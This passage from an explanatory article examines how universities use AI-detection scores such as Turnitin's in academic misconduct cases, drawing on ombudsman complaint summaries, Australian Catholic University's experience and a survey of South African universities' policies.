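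The same case shows how a score can affect how a panel reads other evidence. The student said in the viva that they had used Google to find synonyms, and the panel treated this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA discovered the discrepancy by reading the transcript. It did accept a separate finding of collusion, because the student had received more help than the proofreading policy allowed.

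In the postgraduate's case, the university had unusually strong evidence because the essay cited references that did not exist. The student blamed errors in keeping track of many sources, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university might have had good grounds to reject this explanation, but the OIA was concerned that it had not stated them. The university agreed to reconsider the case.

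The autistic student's university first gave the essay a zero, then found no misconduct when it reconsidered the case. The detector had also flagged an earlier essay that the university had accepted as the student's own work.

In the dissertation case, by contrast, the OIA decided in the university's favour, although the university had no score to rely on. The student admitted to using AI and had not declared it on the required form. The OIA found that the university had considered a suitable range of evidence and drawn the student's attention to the rules.

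In the sixth case, an MBA student used a detector to argue that AI had partly written the feedback on a dissertation. The university replied that its markers had used a standard template, and the OIA did not uphold the complaint. Staff whose own writing gets a high score find it as difficult to disprove as students do.

These summaries are not a representative sample, so they do not show how often universities get AI cases wrong. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the OIA had not seen rapid growth in AI cases, and it rejected 61% of all complaints about academic discipline. Students given light penalties may also be less likely to complain.

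### Australian Catholic University

Bergin (2025) reports in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* that Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. These figures come from internal documents, and ACU called them "substantially overstated".

The AI-detection report for one paramedic student highlighted 84% of their essay. ACU eventually cleared the student, who had submitted dozens of pages of evidence. A nursing student waited six months to be cleared. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs, and she believes this was part of the reason she missed out on a position.

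The university and the journalists disagree about how much the score counted. ACU said it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's report was the only evidence. Bergin cites emails and documents indicating that staff regularly relied on the report alone. Both could be true if staff opened cases based on the score alone and the university dismissed them later, but the students would still have gone through an investigation.

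ACU said it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. That figure includes other kinds of misconduct and cases with too little evidence to decide, so it is not Turnitin's false positive rate. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. No court or ombudsman ruled on these cases. The complaints Bergin describes are largely about procedure: late notice, long delays and requests for students' internet search histories, which ACU says it no longer makes.

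### Contesting a score that has no source

An AI score gives the student no source to check, and companies such as Turnitin do not publish the model or the threshold behind it. When the ACU paramedic student asked for more evidence, the university sent a copy of the original assignment, which was the AI report without the highlighting.

A university could point out that people accept results from other instruments they can't inspect, such as breath tests for alcohol. A laboratory can check a breath-testing device against a sample with a known alcohol content, and researchers can check a detector against texts whose authors they know. In a misconduct case, that second check is useful only if it used the same version of the detector and student writing similar to the work under review.

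Publishing the model's code would probably help students little, since Turnitin itself concedes that it can't always explain individual predictions. More useful disclosures would be:

- the full report, with the passages the detector left out
- the detector's name and version, and the date of the scan
- error rates for that version on similar writing, with the number of texts tested
- results for the student's supervised work, if the university has scanned it
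- the number of earlier cases at the university that began with a flag and ended in dismissal
- the passages the university thinks AI wrote, and the rule it thinks the student broke

The OIA expects universities to share detection reports and all other relevant evidence, including any earlier essays they use for comparison, and recommends that they explain what they think a file's metadata shows. The OIA's *Part A academic disciplinary procedures* adds that interpreting a detection report involves academic judgment, which should be based on evidence. A panel member who finds the highlights convincing should therefore be able to say what evidence supports them.

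The outcome of a dispute about the use of students' data does not change how often a score is wrong. Yang also complained that the University of Minnesota had disclosed private data to ChatGPT and a detector. McKenzie, an administrative law judge, dismissed the complaint, partly because the exam answers shown in the exhibits did not identify Yang. The 2026 disputes over Turnitin training AI on student work likewise concern consent and control over that work.

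### Four positions on using the score

Few universities openly defend the score as sufficient proof. Turnitin advises against using it as the sole basis for action, and a student can't effectively challenge it. Its appeal is that it is quick and cheap and gives every case the same starting point. In its note, the OIA tells universities to consider a range of evidence but does not expressly prohibit findings based on a score alone. In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem (2026) calls on the OIA and the UK's Quality Assurance Agency to rule out such findings explicitly.

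A more common position is that the score can be one item of evidence among several. Mashabane (2026), in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, asked nine South African universities about their practice in June 2026:

| Position | Universities |
|---|---|
| Stopped using AI detection | Cape Town (October 2025), Stellenbosch (end of 2025), Free State (from July 2026) |
| Never used it | Witwatersrand |
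| Treat reports as supporting information | Nelson Mandela, North-West, Vaal University of Technology |
| Use technology within a wider process of human review | Johannesburg, Unisa |

North-West University defends the detector as a "useful initial indicator", with accuracy above 98% and a false positive rate below 1%. The false positive rate is plausible for a leading detector. The accuracy figure depends on the mix of texts tested, and several independent tests found that such detectors missed far more than 2% of AI text.

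The University of Melbourne argues that critics often base their objections on poor free tools, or wrongly assume that a high score leads automatically to an allegation. The university requires staff to find other evidence, which answers the second criticism if staff follow the rule. According to the student union, as reported in the Melbourne student publication Farrago, many allegations after the 2023 launch rested only on the score. The union says that training and policy changes in 2025 improved matters.

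Requiring other evidence is a weak safeguard if that evidence depends on the score. For example, seeing the score may influence a marker's impression of the prose. A panel can test for this by asking whether the other evidence would still point to AI use if nobody had seen the detection report. If it would not, the case rests on the score, even if the file contains many other items.

Some teachers might use the score only as a private prompt to look more closely or talk with the student. This can reveal false references or gaps in understanding that a busy marker would miss, and teachers don't need to rely on the score as proof. Melbourne's student union objects even to this, saying the detector is not reliable enough "to be used on its own to raise a concern". The objection is stronger if a concern quickly becomes a formal investigation. The University of Western Australia's *New research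 shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes the strain of being investigated, though the research covered only 22 accused students.

Once the university makes an allegation, it also has to share the score with the student. The student needs to know what caused the suspicion, and the report may contain something useful to the defense, such as a low score or highlights in the wrong place. Withholding the report would conflict with the OIA's guidance on sharing relevant evidence.

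Universities that have dropped detection usually cite accuracy and fairness. Aformeziem lists Waterloo in Canada, which stopped using Turnitin's detector in September 2025, and Curtin in Australia, which followed in January 2026. Some of the evidence is old. Aformeziem relies partly on the 2023 test of seven detectors. An AI commentator quoted by Mashabane says that detectors work by measuring perplexity, but Turnitin says its model is not programmed to do this.

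A better argument for dropping detection is that it distracts universities from redesigning their assessments. Hanelie Adendorff of Stellenbosch University told Mashabane that detectors risk creating "an enforcement illusion", in which universities believe they control AI use when they mostly do not. Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, takes a similar view. Future Campus' *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia* quotes its guidance that detecting AI use "with certainty" is "all but impossible". A score could still have value as evidence, because a misconduct panel does not need certainty. But the lack of certainty does support TEQSA's main recommendation, to obtain secure evidence of learning in other ways. Future Campus' *From Compass to Map* (2025) also presents redesign as the alternative to an arms race over detection.

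Dropping the detector has drawbacks too. Teachers will still suspect some essays, and without a score they may rely more on their own impressions, which are often wrong. Oral exams and staged drafts provide better evidence, but Aformeziem acknowledges that they take more staff time per student.

The University of Sydney avoids part of the problem by allowing AI in some assessments, as Bergin reports. In those assessments, even a perfectly accurate score would not prove misconduct.
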